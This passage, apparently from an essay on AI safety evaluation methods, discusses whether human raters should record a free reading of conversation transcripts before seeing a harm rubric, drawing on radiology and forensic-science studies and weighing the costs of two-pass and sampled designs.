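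Committing to a judgment first made the radiologists more independent of the tool. When it reported a finding, those who had seen its conclusions from the start agreed with it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who had committed first. On findings where experts usually agree, those who saw the conclusions from the start were slightly more accurate when the tool was right (96% against 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%). These gaps are small for a study of 19 people, and overall accuracy was almost the same, at 91% and 90%. Fogliato and colleagues also cite mixed results from earlier experiments with non-experts. In one, people relied less on wrong advice if they had decided first, and in another the order made no difference.

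The experiment is only loosely comparable to rating with a rubric, because the tool gave radiologists a verdict, while a rubric gives raters standards for reaching their own. A rater who ignores a sound criterion makes a mistake, unlike a radiologist who ignores a wrong verdict. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a recorded first reading stays independent than that the second reading will be good.

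Forensic science has a stricter version of the procedure. In 2015 the psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues proposed *linear sequential unmasking*, in which a fingerprint examiner documents the print from the crime scene before seeing the suspect's. The examiner can revise that analysis, but only within limits and on the record. This makes examiners less likely to find features in a smudged print just because the suspect's print has them. A rater who knows the rubric could read a listed harm into an ambiguous reply, and her locked first answer would show that she had not noticed that harm before reading the rubric. But the forensic procedure withholds information that should not affect the analysis, whereas a rubric is supposed to affect the score.

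### The costs of a second pass

A rater who rereads a 16-turn conversation against a dozen criteria will need more time. The radiologists who committed to a judgment first took no longer on average than the others, at a little over three minutes per image, but they were mostly confirming what they had already decided.

A second pass also means reading disturbing material again. Ganguli and colleagues gave their reviewers warnings, a preview that let them skip a transcript, and a survey about their well-being. The reviewers generally reported few negative emotions, but they did not have to reread each conversation to check for every kind of harm on a list.

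It is also hard to keep the rubric from influencing the free reading, because raters remember it after the first transcript. A rater could instead read a batch of fifty transcripts and record her first impressions of them all before seeing the rubric. That works only for her first batch, and by the time she returns to the early transcripts she will have forgotten much of what they said.

Developers could avoid both the memory problem and the reluctance to revise by using different raters for the two passes, with one group never seeing the rubric and the other reading it before scoring. But a difference between the two scores could then come from the raters instead of the rubric. With one rater per pass, if the first were lenient and the second strict, the rubric would seem to catch more harm. Using several raters on each pass would reduce this problem but multiply the cost.

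Using two passes on only a random sample, and giving the rubric first for everything else, would take less rater time. The sample would provide new harms to add to the rubric and a rough estimate of the share of harms the rubric leaves out. In the invented example, 12 of the 68 harms caught on the free reading are unlisted, or 18%, which is close to the true figure of 20%. It is also well below the 40% at which raters who read first would catch more. If the sample showed that half of the harms were unlisted, the developer should rewrite the rubric before deciding when to show it.
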